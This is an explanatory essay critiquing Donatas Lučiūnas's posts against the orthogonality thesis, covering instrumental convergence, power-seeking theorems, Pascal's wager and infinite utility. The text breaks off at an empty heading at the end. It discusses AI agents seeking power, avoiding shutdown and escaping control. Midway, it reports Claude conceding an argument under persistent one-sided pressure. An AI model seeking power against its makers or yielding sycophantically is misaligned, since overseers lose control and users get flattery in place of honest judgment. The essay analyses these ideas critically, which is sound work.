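# Donatas Lučiūnas's argument against the orthogonality thesis

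## The orthogonality thesis and the posts against it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a possible mind, especially an artificial one, can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. In a series of posts from 2023 and 2024, most of them on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Donatas Lučiūnas argues that the thesis is false. He holds that an intelligent agent can never rule out a goal it does not yet know, must prepare for such a goal, and will therefore seek power regardless of what its makers wanted from it. Most readers who replied thought he had misunderstood the thesis, so its exact wording matters.

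### The thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal (at right angles) because an agent's place on one does not fix its place on the other. By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

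One of Bostrom's examples, a machine that cares only about paperclips, has become the standard one. Its final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It needs steel, electricity and money to make them, so each becomes an instrumental goal, something it wants only because it helps with the final goal. A machine that wanted to make postage stamps instead would have nearly the same instrumental goals. Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones. One of these is staying in existence, since a machine that has been switched off can't make paperclips or stamps. Power is another, and a very general one. It is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and an agent seeks power when it acts to widen that range.

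The is–ought gap is a much older idea. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, noticed that writers on morals move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be done without explaining the step. Suppose the paperclip maker knows everything about metallurgy and exactly how much people would mind becoming raw material. These facts don't imply that it ought to stop unless it has some other "ought" to start from. They don't imply that it ought to make paperclips either; the machine just does whatever leads to more of them.

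The argument in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki article that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, needs only a modest version of Hume's point, which is that one can separate questions of fact from questions of value and answer the factual ones on their own. How many paperclips a plan would yield and which plan would yield the most are both questions of fact, and an agent could answer them very well without considering whether paperclips are worth having.

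Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If Hume is right, no discovery about morality could by itself change the paperclip maker's goal. Even if he is wrong, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce, or it might be extremely intelligent and never form beliefs that motivate it. Bostrom also considers the possibility that there are objective moral facts which any fully rational agent would grasp and act on. The thesis could still hold, because an agent might plan flawlessly and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he need not be stupid, and he can plan as well as anybody.

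This matters because Lučiūnas claims that the thesis depends on there being no objective goal, meaning one that every rational agent ought to pursue whatever it wants. He calls such a goal a "fundamental ought" or a "rational goal". Bostrom's version of the thesis does not depend on that assumption.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one, and illustrates both by imagining that aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. The weak form is that, since a mind can solve this problem, some possible agent would solve it without payment because it wants paperclips. The strong form is that such an agent needs no peculiar twist or blind spot in its design, and any difficulty comes from the goal itself. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even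 and odd, however much they were paid, so an agent's inability to do it doesn't count against the thesis.

The strong form would be false if a paperclip maker had to be slightly less intelligent to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless, so that a superintelligence making them for the aliens' money would outperform one making them for their own sake. Yudkowsky adds that it would also be in doubt if agents had special difficulty keeping goals other than kindness. Lučiūnas's argument, if it worked, would expose a similar difficulty, since he thinks reflection pulls every intelligent agent away from its original goal.

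### What would refute it

The thesis is about what is possible. Take almost any goal *G* and any level of intelligence *n*; then among all possible agents there is at least one, call it *A*, with that goal and at least that much intelligence:

$$\exists A:\ \text{goal}(A)=G \ \text{ and }\ \text{intelligence}(A)\ge n$$

The thesis leaves open what most agents want, what companies are likely to build, and how hard it would be to give a machine an intended goal. Yudkowsky points out that some designs do not suit some goals, but this does not contradict the thesis, which requires only that some design suits each goal. To refute the thesis, one has to show that there are many goals that no possible agent above some level of intelligence has.

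Under his first post, Lučiūnas wrote that "one proof is enough" to disprove the thesis, and that he would therefore stick to the case of an agent without a goal. But the behaviour of such an agent does not show whether an agent that wants paperclips is possible. For that he needs a further claim, which he made in the same discussion, that seeking power is the only rational goal and an agent that understands this will dismiss all others. This would refute the thesis if it held for every intelligent agent. Yudkowsky gives a very similar claim, that any AI will end up pursuing only its own survival however people build it, as an example of what the thesis rules out.

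Lučiūnas's conclusion is the kind of claim needed to refute the thesis, but a claim about every possible design is hard to establish. Yudkowsky calculates that if each design is a string of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 designs, and any of them could be a counterexample to a statement of the form "no mind does this". He admits that this argument is very generic and would work equally well for any property a mind might have. It does at least show that it is harder to establish a claim about all possible minds than to establish that an exception exists.

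A commenter under the first post asked Lučiūnas whether a machine can reason well about how to achieve more or less any goal and, if it can, why nobody could make it carry out the plans it finds. Lučiūnas said no to the first question and added that this was exactly his point. That answer is difficult to defend, because people who want paperclips only for the money reason about them perfectly well, and nothing in that reasoning depends on why they want them.

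The same disagreement came up under a later post, "Orthogonality thesis seems wrong", where Lučiūnas had written that the thesis assumes there are no objective norms. One commenter replied that the thesis is about whether a given agent could have a given goal, not whether such norms exist, and reduced it to the question "can a very intelligent agent be bad?" The commenter's answer was yes, because an agent could ignore objective norms even if they existed. Another commenter doubted that objective norms exist, but thought the practical question was whether a powerful AI could have any of a wide range of goals, including some that clash with human values. This commenter added that there would be reason for concern even if only some of the bad goals were possible.

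Lučiūnas was using a different notion of the thesis, as an exchange under *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, the last post in the series, shows. A commenter wrote that if an AI can be given any final goal, however smart it is, then that already is orthogonality. Lučiūnas disagreed, saying that orthogonality is when the agent *follows* any goal it is given. This is partly right, because a machine that drops its goal as soon as it thinks hard hardly has that goal as a final goal in Bostrom's sense. But Lučiūnas would still have to show that every machine that thinks hard would drop its goal, and the definition does not help with that.

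Other critics of the thesis avoid this burden by not disputing the possibility claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the name, because many people hear "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated" and so mistake an argument about what could exist for one about what is likely. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, and argues only that training, competition and self-modification would favour minds that value intelligence itself. That claim is much easier to defend than the one Lučiūnas set out to prove.

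### The posts

He came at the subject seven times.

1. "Orthogonality thesis is wrong" was online by 17 March 2023, the date of a web-archive copy that a commenter later linked to. An agent that does not know its goal reasons, from premises Lučiūnas regards as self-evident, that it may have one and so ought to prepare for any.
2. In *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's), he turns to outcomes of infinite utility, utility being a number for how much an agent prefers an outcome. Nobody can show that there are none, he argues, so the mere chance of one must govern what the agent does.
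3. In *God vs AI scientifically* he compares the objective goal to God, whose existence scientists doubt but do not rule out, and draws up a small decision table in which pursuing that goal comes out best.
4. "Orthogonality thesis seems wrong" is a short question to the forum. Nobody has found any objective norms, but to conclude that there are none is to argue from ignorance, so why do so many people accept the thesis?
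5. *AGI is impossible to control*, a statement on Futurium, a discussion site of the European Commission, was up by 11 January 2024. Here the unknown thing is a threat: the machine does not know what it does not know, there might be threats among it, and so it must find and eliminate them.
6. *Alignment is not intelligent*, from late 2024, contains a long debate with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, which ends with the chatbot conceding that the thesis appears false "in its strongest form". This is weak evidence. A commenter remarked in the same discussion that anyone who pushes a language model hard enough can convince it of a lot of things, though Lučiūnas denied having pushed.
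7. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, also from late 2024, is a puzzle about an agent that makes cups and knows that on New Year's Eve its goal will change to paperclips.

Lučiūnas's posts vary widely in setting but make almost the same argument. There may be a goal that matters and that the agent does not know, and a rational agent has to take this possibility into account. Since it cannot tell which goal this will turn out to be, it can prepare only by becoming able to achieve as many different goals as possible, which means seeking power. The goal it got from its makers or its training then comes second, so alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, must fail. Depending on the post, the goal is unknown because the agent has not found out what its goal is, because an objective goal may exist, or because the agent's goal may change later.

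Unlike some people who reject the thesis, Lučiūnas does not expect a clever machine to discover morality and become kind. When a commenter on *God vs AI scientifically* suggested that shared incentives might account for much of human morality, he answered that his fundamental goal has nothing in common with human morality, and that an AI seeking power without restraint would be a disaster for humanity. He and his critics largely agree about the danger. Kristijonas Cyras, the only person to reply on Futurium, thought the last step of the argument there did not follow from the first two, but noted that it essentially matches instrumental convergence, which people who work on AI safety already take seriously. The dispute is over the preceding step, which requires the agent to care about a goal it does not have.

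### The reception

LessWrong readers heavily downvoted these posts, and Lučiūnas kept asking for reasons. Under the first post, he appealed to Bostrom by name, saying he had received many downvotes and no arguments. He ended the second by asking for help finding his mistake, and he asked readers of the third not to rush to downvote unless they could refute it. By late 2024 he was offering to pay for a debate, or for an introduction to someone who would make sure nobody overlooked his concern.

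Lučiūnas did get arguments, some of them long and patient, but the discussions tended to stall over the burden of proof. He would ask his critics to prove that the unknown goal or the infinite outcome does not exist, and they would reply that the proof was up to him. Under *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible*, one commenter listed half a dozen faults in the post and then refused to continue, comparing Lučiūnas to a wrestler who, once pinned, insists that he can still move his little finger. Lučiūnas replied that the commenter was the one moving the finger.

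One commenter on the first post was more patient, finding the downvotes somewhat unfair and attributing them to the blunt title. The commenter thought the idea that an agent with no other goals would seek power by default was interesting and deserved a fair discussion, whether or not the orthogonality thesis was true. Lučiūnas thanked the commenter but made a broader claim, writing that the absence of a goal was only one of many starting points that lead to power.

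## An agent that does not know its goal

The first post, "Orthogonality thesis is wrong", contains a short proof written from the agent's point of view. Commenters quoted its main lines while disputing them. Those lines, together with Lučiūnas's replies, give this argument:

1. I do not know my goal.
2. I may have a goal.
3. So I ought to prepare for any goal.
4. Preparing for any goal means seeking power.
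5. So I ought to seek power.

Lučiūnas said that the proof makes no assumptions because it starts from self-evident truths, and a commenter replied that self-evident truths are assumptions too. Still, the first two premises are easy to grant. To defend the possibility of an undiscovered goal, Lučiūnas cited Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Fitch's paradox of knowability, which he took to prove that some truths are unknowable. The commenter agreed that such truths exist, but pointed out that this doesn't show that any particular statement may be one of them. Lučiūnas hardly needed the theorems, because premise 2 requires only that the agent can't rule out having a goal, which is true of any agent with no idea what its goal is.

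He later restated the argument as a rule with three cases. An agent that knows its goal should pursue it. If it knows that it has no goal, it can do anything, because nothing matters to it. If it doesn't know, it should prepare for any goal. He thinks people confuse the last two cases, a mistake they would not make elsewhere. Not having heard of any threats doesn't make a person safe. Health organizations recommend regular check-ups because people who feel well may still be ill. Nobody has found aliens, but scientists keep looking rather than assume there are none.

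Lučiūnas is right that something can exist without our knowing of it. But a person who goes for a check-up already wants to be healthy. Someone who didn't care whether they lived or died would have just as much reason to think they might be ill, but no reason to see a doctor. One commenter noted that these examples are all about humans, who often care about goals they may form later, and said this is an instinct and not a logical necessity.

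It is also unclear what it means to have a goal without knowing it. Another commenter thought Lučiūnas was counting something as a goal only if the agent knows about it. But a machine could want paperclips for their own sake, and make them, without describing itself as wanting them. If nothing in the machine favours any outcome over another, it has no final goal to discover, and the goal it is preparing for would have to come from outside it.

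### From not knowing to preparing

Commenters challenged the word "ought", which first appears in premise 3. They asked why an agent without a goal would care about its future states, and why, if it might turn out to have a goal, it would try to fulfil that goal rather than thwart or ignore it.

A little notation makes the problem easier to see. Suppose the agent has a list of goals that might be its own. Let $p_i$ be its credence (the probability it assigns) that goal $i$ is the one, and let $V_i(a)$ be how well action $a$ would serve that goal. The agent could then rank its actions by

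$$\text{score}(a)=k\sum_i p_i\,V_i(a)$$

If $k$ is 1, the agent favours actions that would serve whatever goal it turns out to have. If $k$ is −1, it works against that goal, and if $k$ is 0, all actions are equally good. New evidence can change the $p_i$ and better reasoning can improve the agent's estimates of the $V_i$, but neither determines what $k$ should be, which is another instance of Hume's is–ought gap. Premise 3 amounts to assuming that $k$ is positive.

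Lučiūnas had two answers. The first was that his critics also had something to prove, namely that the agent does not care about its future. He asked them to choose between two claims. One was that an agent does nothing unless it has a goal, and the other was that it does nothing if it is certain it will never have one. He thought the first was the unproven one. A commenter replied that someone reasoning about all possible agents cannot assume either. That seems right, and it is a bigger problem for Lučiūnas than for his critics, because he claims that every intelligent agent will prepare and they need only one counterexample.

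His other answer was that the "ought" is inherent, not assumed, because an agent would have to know everything before it could conclude that it has no goal. A commenter had asked why the agent should care about preparing, and observed that any answer invites another "why?" until somebody stops at an "ought". Lučiūnas asked in turn why assuming no inherent "ought" is better than assuming one. But his critics don't need to assume that there is none. Incomplete knowledge keeps the agent from settling whether it has a goal, but that doesn't explain why the unsettled question should make it do anything.

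People who try to design machines that learn their values have run into the same difficulty. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, remarks that such a machine can't start out with no motivations, because a blank slate would have no motivation to do anything, including learning. He then describes an agent that is unsure of its goal and does act. It considers several utility functions $u$, each of which assigns a number to every way the world $w$ could be, and it chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

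$$\sum_w P(w\mid e,a)\sum_u u(w)\,P(C(u)\mid w)$$

Here $e$ is the agent's evidence so far, and $C(u)$ is the statement that $u$ is the correct utility function. This is a more careful version of the earlier sum with $k$ set to 1. The agent cares about the correct utility function because its designers told it to maximize this quantity.

Even an agent like this, which is unsure of its goal and cares about getting it right, may prefer not to find out what the goal is. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent gives equal credence to two views, that only cakes matter and that only deaths matter (the more the better). It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer which view is right, and it has worked out that the answer would be cake. If it asks, it will value only cake and bake one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths,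 for a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. Armstrong treats this as a design fault and proposes, roughly, that the agent should never be able to predict which way its own actions will shift its credences about the correct utility function.

### From preparing to power

Suppose now that the agent does care about fulfilling its unknown goal. Premise 4 then has real support, some of it from economics. A diner has to book a restaurant today for dinner tomorrow, and doesn't know whether she will feel like fish or steak. Each is equally likely, and a dinner is worth 1 to her if it is what she feels like and 0 if it isn't. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 0.5 to her on average, and so is one that serves only steak, but one that serves both is worth 1. In general, if she will be in mood $s$ with probability $p_s$, a menu $M$ is worth

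$$V(M)=\sum_s p_s\,\max_{x\in M}u_s(x)$$

Adding a dish to a menu can raise the value of the best choice but never lower it, so a menu is always at least as good as a shorter one that it contains. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, starts instead with a person who likes to keep options open in this way, and proves that, given a further consistency condition, the person chooses as if uncertain about their future tastes.

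The diner prefers the longer menu because she wants a good dinner tomorrow. If she didn't care, every restaurant would be worth the same to her, however unsure she was about her tastes. Even though she does care, more options aren't always worth what she would have to give up for them. If some drawback reduced the value of the restaurant with both dishes by 0.6, she would do better at the one that serves only fish. Lučiūnas argues that more power, by definition, always gives an agent more options, which may be true, but the agent has to give up something to get them.

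The diner also has preferences only about dishes, but somebody on a diet might prefer a restaurant that has no cake, which is a preference about the menu itself. Commenters on the first post suggested several goals of this kind, such as "do not prepare", doing minimal work, causing minimal harm or using minimum resources. An agent that wants the least harm in the world might seek power to stop others from causing it, but one that wants only to cause as little harm as possible itself would do better to sit still. Since the unknown goal could be one of these, gathering power doesn't prepare the agent for every goal. Lučiūnas answered that power is the only rational goal, which assumes the conclusion his argument was supposed to establish.

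The best-known mathematical results on the subject come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states. An agent moves from state to state and collects a reward that depends on which state it is in, and a reward function, which says how much each state is worth, plays the part of a goal. The power of a state is how well an agent starting there could do on average over many reward functions:

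$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can get starting from $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control where it starts. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

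Turner and his co-authors prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to go where more options remain. "Most" here means roughly that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will make it optimal to go where there are more options as where there are fewer. An agent that has been switched off has only one option left, so most reward functions make it optimal to stay on.

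This is a precise form of instrumental convergence, but Lučiūnas's conclusion doesn't follow from it. The result holds for most reward functions, but some make shutting down the best choice. Power also depends on which goals one averages over. As Turner and colleagues note, if the only goal considered is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the most power. And in their model every reward function has at least one optimal policy, which they use to represent a highly intelligent agent. So the model allows perfect competence at every goal it can express, which Lučiūnas thinks is impossible.

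The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people read too much into these theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that an agent maximizes its own values, not shuffled versions of them, so we can infer little about what it will do from facts about the shuffled versions. This last objection has less force against Lučiūnas, because an agent that wants to achieve its goal but has no idea what that goal is would have to average over many possible goals.

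Another of Thorstad's objections also applies to such an agent. Its designers could replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see that these states are much alike concedes that the number of states is not a good guide to what agents would do. Power in this technical sense is just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales.

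An agent also has to stop preparing at some point. Gerardus Mercator, a LessWrong commenter, showed this with an example that scores a strategy by the expected number of paperclips in existence, added up over all future time. A machine that spends for ever on self-preservation never makes a paperclip, so it scores 0. A machine that makes one paperclip before turning to self-preservation scores $p \times x$, where $p$ is the chance that it succeeds in making the paperclip and $x$ is the paperclip's expected lifetime. The second machine probably doesn't survive as long, but it scores higher. Mercator expected a real paperclip maker to seek a great deal of power, perhaps as much as it could get, until it judged itself safe enough to start on its goal. Similarly, if an agent that doesn't know its goal prepares for ever, it will never achieve any of the goals it is preparing for, unless one of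 them happens to be power.

### Competition instead of logic

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the 2026 essay that defends a weaker claim than Lučiūnas's, describes a similar future but attributes it to competition. It grants that pure reason cannot compel a mind that starts from no assumptions, so it drops premise 3 and does not require that agents be argued into caring about their options. A machine that wants paperclips has to preserve its idea of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changes, and has to keep translating between that idea and whatever it now thinks the world is made of. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake can spend the same effort on getting ahead. After enough rounds of competition, the agents that remain are mostly ones whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open.

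The essay concedes that much depends on whether a machine with a silly goal could win just once, early on, and then suppress all its rivals. It answers that permanent control is so hard that the winner would have to keep getting smarter. That may be true, but it gives the winner no reason to stop wanting paperclips. A commenter raised a different doubt, noting that ants thrive without much intelligence. If small programs can copy themselves using very few resources, competition might favour huge numbers of simple ones. These are empirical questions, and the essay lists observations that would count against its view, such as self-modifying machines keeping their original goals.

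A commenter on *Alignment is not intelligent* had suggested this route to Lučiūnas. The commenter distinguished the goals a newly created intelligence could have from the goals of those that survived after many intelligences had competed for resources. Lučiūnas answered that he was not talking about this. He wanted the conclusion to follow from reasoning alone.

### The dialogue with Claude

In the debate with Claude, Lučiūnas asked the chatbot to defend the thesis while he attacked it. He began by describing an intelligence that has no goal but notices that it may have preferences later, and so prepares for as many as possible. Claude immediately asked why an intelligence without goals would care about its future preferences, an objection LessWrong readers had made the year before. Lučiūnas agreed that such caring is like a goal, but said that it arises from uncertainty about the future,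 which is undeniable. Claude found this "quite compelling" and restated his argument for him.

Claude dropped two other objections at the same point. The first was that moderate abilities might be enough for most future preferences. Lučiūnas answered that more power always means more options. The second, which is Bostrom's own position, was that final goals could still vary even if agents share some instrumental ones. Lučiūnas left this unanswered, saying his "narrow point" was only that there is no intelligence without a goal, and Claude didn't raise the objection again. The narrow point is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Gerardus Mercator, who read the conversation, was willing to accept that anything intelligent can probably be described as having a goal, but saw no logical connection between this and the conclusion that the goal must be maximum power.

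Claude then proposed an intelligence that computes but never acts, and began to doubt the idea in the same message. It next suggested a machine that can plan only a limited distance ahead. Lučiūnas accepted that this machine wouldn't seek power, but said that its intelligence was limited. Claude then conceded, and described the thesis as pairing any intelligence with any goals "(or no goals)". Bostrom's thesis doesn't include the words "or no goals", so an argument about agents that have no goal can't refute it.

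Lučiūnas asked Claude to look again for weak spots, and Claude raised several but rejected them all. One was a machine that understands the whole argument for seeking power but doesn't act on it. Claude ruled this out as an artificial limitation. But if intelligence is skill at predicting and planning, as Bostrom uses the word, such a machine could be just as intelligent.

Chatbots make this kind of concession easily. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had a simulated user talk to 13 of them about 38 topics, including free will and the existence of God, and checked whether each chatbot's position followed the user's. The median rate of such agreement was 50% when the user asked for the chatbot's opinion and 79% when the user argued for one side without asking. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*,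 found that models accept a counterargument more often when it comes from a user as a follow-up than when they compare both sides at once, and that detailed reasoning sways them even when its conclusion is wrong. Lučiūnas argued one side, in detail, over several turns. Claude might well have agreed with him if he had argued just as firmly for the thesis, so its concession is very weak evidence for his argument.

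### Agents that have a goal

A commenter on *Alignment is not intelligent* objected that the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover intelligences that have no goal, so the post might not have argued against it. Lučiūnas replied that he could have started from an intelligence with a goal and reached the same conclusion, since "most of the logic is reusable".

It is difficult to see how Lučiūnas's rule for agents that don't know their goal applies to the paperclip maker, which knows its goal. By his own rule, an agent that knows its goal should pursue it, and the paperclip maker can't make paperclips from steel it sets aside for some other goal. Lučiūnas would have to show that the paperclip maker is in some way mistaken about what it should be doing. An objective goal might override the one it has, or it might not keep its present goal for long. He tried both arguments in later posts.

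## The wager that an objective goal exists

The paperclip maker knows its goal, but Lučiūnas thinks it can't be sure that this is the goal it ought to have. An objective goal may exist, and he gives two arguments that this possibility should lead an agent to neglect its given goal, the one it got from its makers or its training. Both arguments resemble Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, held that anyone unsure whether God exists should bet that he does, because the bet risks a finite stake for a possible infinite reward.

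### Whether an objective goal is possible

Lučiūnas argues that "there is no objective goal" is an assumption, while "there may be one" is not. He appeals to four ideas, but none of them quite establishes this. An argument from ignorance is the fallacy of treating a claim as false because nobody has shown that it is true, or as true because nobody has shown that it is false. Hitchens's razor is the maxim that people may dismiss without evidence any claim made without evidence. Lučiūnas takes it to mean that any proposition is possible until somebody disproves it, which is nearly the opposite. Fitch's paradox is a proof that if every truth can be known, then every truth is known by somebody, so if there is a truth that nobody knows, there is also one that nobody could know. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a computer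 could list them, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms.

Under *Orthogonality thesis is wrong*, Lučiūnas conceded that the last two results don't mean that every claim may be true, but he thought most statements people can think of, such as "aliens exist", may be true and unknowable.

He could have found better support in the literature on Pascal. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson discuss whether a rational person may give God's existence a credence of exactly zero. They compare God's existence to Goldbach's conjecture in number theory, which is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but which someone who has seen no proof either way should not be certain about. An agent could be unsure in the same way whether an objective goal exists.

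Still, a credence has to be in something definite. A commenter on *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* wrote that an undefined term has no probability, and another compared infinite value to dividing by zero. *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, parodies a similar wager by arguing that everyone should pray to an "Omnibenevolent Square Circle" because doing so might do infinitely more good than anything else. Lučiūnas replied to the first commenter that unless somebody proves that "an outcome with infinite utility" is nonsense, its probability is above zero. He has a point, since one can be unsure whether a phrase makes sense. But he defines the objective goal as one that follows from first principles by logic alone, and until he explains how logic alone could yield a goal, it is hard to know what the credence is in.

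Rival claims also have to share the available credence. A commenter on *God vs AI scientifically* agreed that an unjustified claim doesn't have zero credibility, because then its opposite would be certain, and Lučiūnas took this as agreement with his premise. But the commenter had added that if there are *N* rival claims, each can have a credence of at most 1/*N*. This is right if the claims exclude one another and nothing favours any of them. The list of possible objective goals is endless, and includes making as many paperclips as possible, making as few as possible, maximizing happiness and maximizing suffering. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, mentions that there is no way to pick a whole number at random with every number equally likely. For the same reason, an endless list of goals can't all get equal credence, and nearly all of them must get very little.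 An agent might think it fairly likely that there is some objective goal and have almost no credence in any particular one.

### Infinite utility

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an action has a probability $p$ of leading to infinite utility, and otherwise leads to some finite utility $f$, its expected utility is

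$$p\times\infty+(1-p)\times f=\infty$$

This holds for any $p$ above zero. Lučiūnas concludes that an agent that can't rule out an outcome of infinite utility will do whatever might lead to that outcome, and that nobody will be able to control the agent.

He took this rule from LessWrong's page on Pascal's mugging, and told commenters who rejected it that they disagreed with that page, not with him. But Pascal's mugging is a problem. In Bostrom's version, which Hájek and Jackson retell, a mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks the promise has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being true, and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet, though most people think he shouldn't.

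Lučiūnas doesn't regard this as a weakness. Investors, experimenters and people who guard against rare threats take small chances seriously, and he thinks machines will do so better. One commenter followed the logic but said they did not act on far-fetched infinities. Lučiūnas answered that people lack an "unavoidable urge to be rational" which an AGI would have.

Infinite utility would give a perfectly rational agent little help in choosing what to do, though. Suppose Pascal tosses a coin and bets on God only if it lands heads. His expected utility is still infinite, because half of infinity is infinity. The same is true if he bets on God only after winning a lottery with a million tickets. Hájek argues that this may be true of anything Pascal could do, since any action might end with him betting on God. Similarly, if making paperclips has a tiny chance of leading to the infinite outcome,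 it has the same expected utility as a lifelong search for that outcome.

An agent could break ties between infinite expected utilities by preferring a 0.9 chance of infinity to a 0.1 chance, which seems sensible but is an extra rule. Infinite negative utility is another problem. A commenter gave the example of an action with a 99% chance of infinite utility and a 0.001% chance of infinite disutility. The sum of the two is undefined, so the action has no expected utility. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, thinks that many agents would give some credence to both infinite utility and infinite disutility for every option, which would leave them with no guidance. He considers a proposal to use surreal numbers, a number system in which 0.9 of an infinite quantity is more than 0.1 of it and an infinite quantity minus itself is zero. This removes the ties and the undefined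 sums, but a small chance of infinity still outweighs anything finite. So this part of Lučiūnas's argument can survive for agents that assign infinite utilities.

An agent need not assign infinite utilities, and the usual axioms of expected utility theory exclude them. If you prefer salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, the axioms require that some gamble between salvation and nothing be exactly as good to you as the dollar. If salvation is infinitely good, there is no such gamble, because any chance of salvation is better than the dollar. An agent's utilities can also have a ceiling. For example, a machine might assign 1 to outcomes with at least one paperclip and 0 to the rest. Branwen finds ceilings odd, because an immortal agent that reached its ceiling would have no reason to do anything more. But the orthogonality thesis only requires such agents to be possible.

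Even if utility is unbounded, it measures what the agent itself prefers. For a paperclip maker that values every additional paperclip equally, infinite utility means infinitely many paperclips. It might seek a great deal of power for a chance at that outcome, and its makers might well be unable to stop it, but its goal would still be to make paperclips. The argument from infinite utility therefore gives some support to instrumental convergence but none to the claim that intelligent agents abandon their given goals.

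### The decision table

*God vs AI scientifically* deals with this by making the objective goal one of the agent's options. Stored copies of the post lack its table, but the comments describe enough of it for a reconstruction:

| | An objective goal exists | No objective goal exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue the objective goal | better | empty |
| Pursue the given goal | worse | empty |

The entries on the left must favour the objective goal, since Lučiūnas concludes that pursuing it is best. He explained that the entries on the right are empty-set symbols rather than zeros, because without an objective goal there is no scale to measure anything by. He therefore thinks the left-hand column determines which choice is best. The agent has to find the objective goal before pursuing it, and he regards finding it as basically the same as seeking power.

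Here is an example with numbers. A paperclip maker has a credence of 0.01 that there is an objective goal. Searching for it would cost 30 paperclips and, if it exists, would add 0.5 to the machine's chance of fulfilling it. Let $V$ be the value of fulfilling it, in paperclips, and suppose that paperclips count only if there is no objective goal. Searching then gains 0.01 × 0.5 × $V$, or 0.005$V$, and costs 0.99 × 30, or 29.7. It is worth doing if

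$$0.005\,V>29.7,\quad\text{that is,}\quad V>5{,}940$$

If paperclips counted in both columns, the cost would be 30 and $V$ would have to exceed 6,000, so that assumption hardly matters.

If the entries on the right are empty, nothing can replace the 29.7. As a commenter pointed out, the expected value of both actions is then undefined, because 0.99 times an undefined quantity is undefined, and so is any sum that includes it. Zeros would support Lučiūnas's conclusion, since searching would then have the higher expected value for any positive $V$. But a zero would mean that losing 30 paperclips makes no difference to the machine if there is no objective goal, which contradicts its goal of making paperclips.

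The same commenter described a machine to which the table would apply, one whose goal is to maximize whatever function appears in a letter on Mount Everest. Finding the letter matters enormously to this machine, and if there is no letter, nothing it does has any value to it. But a machine that only thinks it might be in this position may still get most of its expected value from its current goal.

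Lučiūnas referred the commenter to a reply he had given somebody else, in which he conceded that if there turns out to be no objective goal, the agent should fall back on its given goal and use that to fill in the right-hand column. He added that this will never happen, because the truth about the objective goal may be unknowable. But the agent can fill in the column without learning the truth, just as someone who buys fire insurance counts the premium as a cost without knowing whether the house will burn down. Unknowability also weakens the case for searching. If the agent can never find out what the objective goal is, searching may add nothing to its chance of fulfilling it, and then the agent gives up 29.7 paperclips for no gain, however large $V$ is.

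The commenter answered that the agent could always be wrong about the objective goal, no matter how long it searched, so it has to decide how sure to be before acting on the best option it knows. This framing is sensible, and it allows for an agent that hardly searches at all.

### Comparing the two goals

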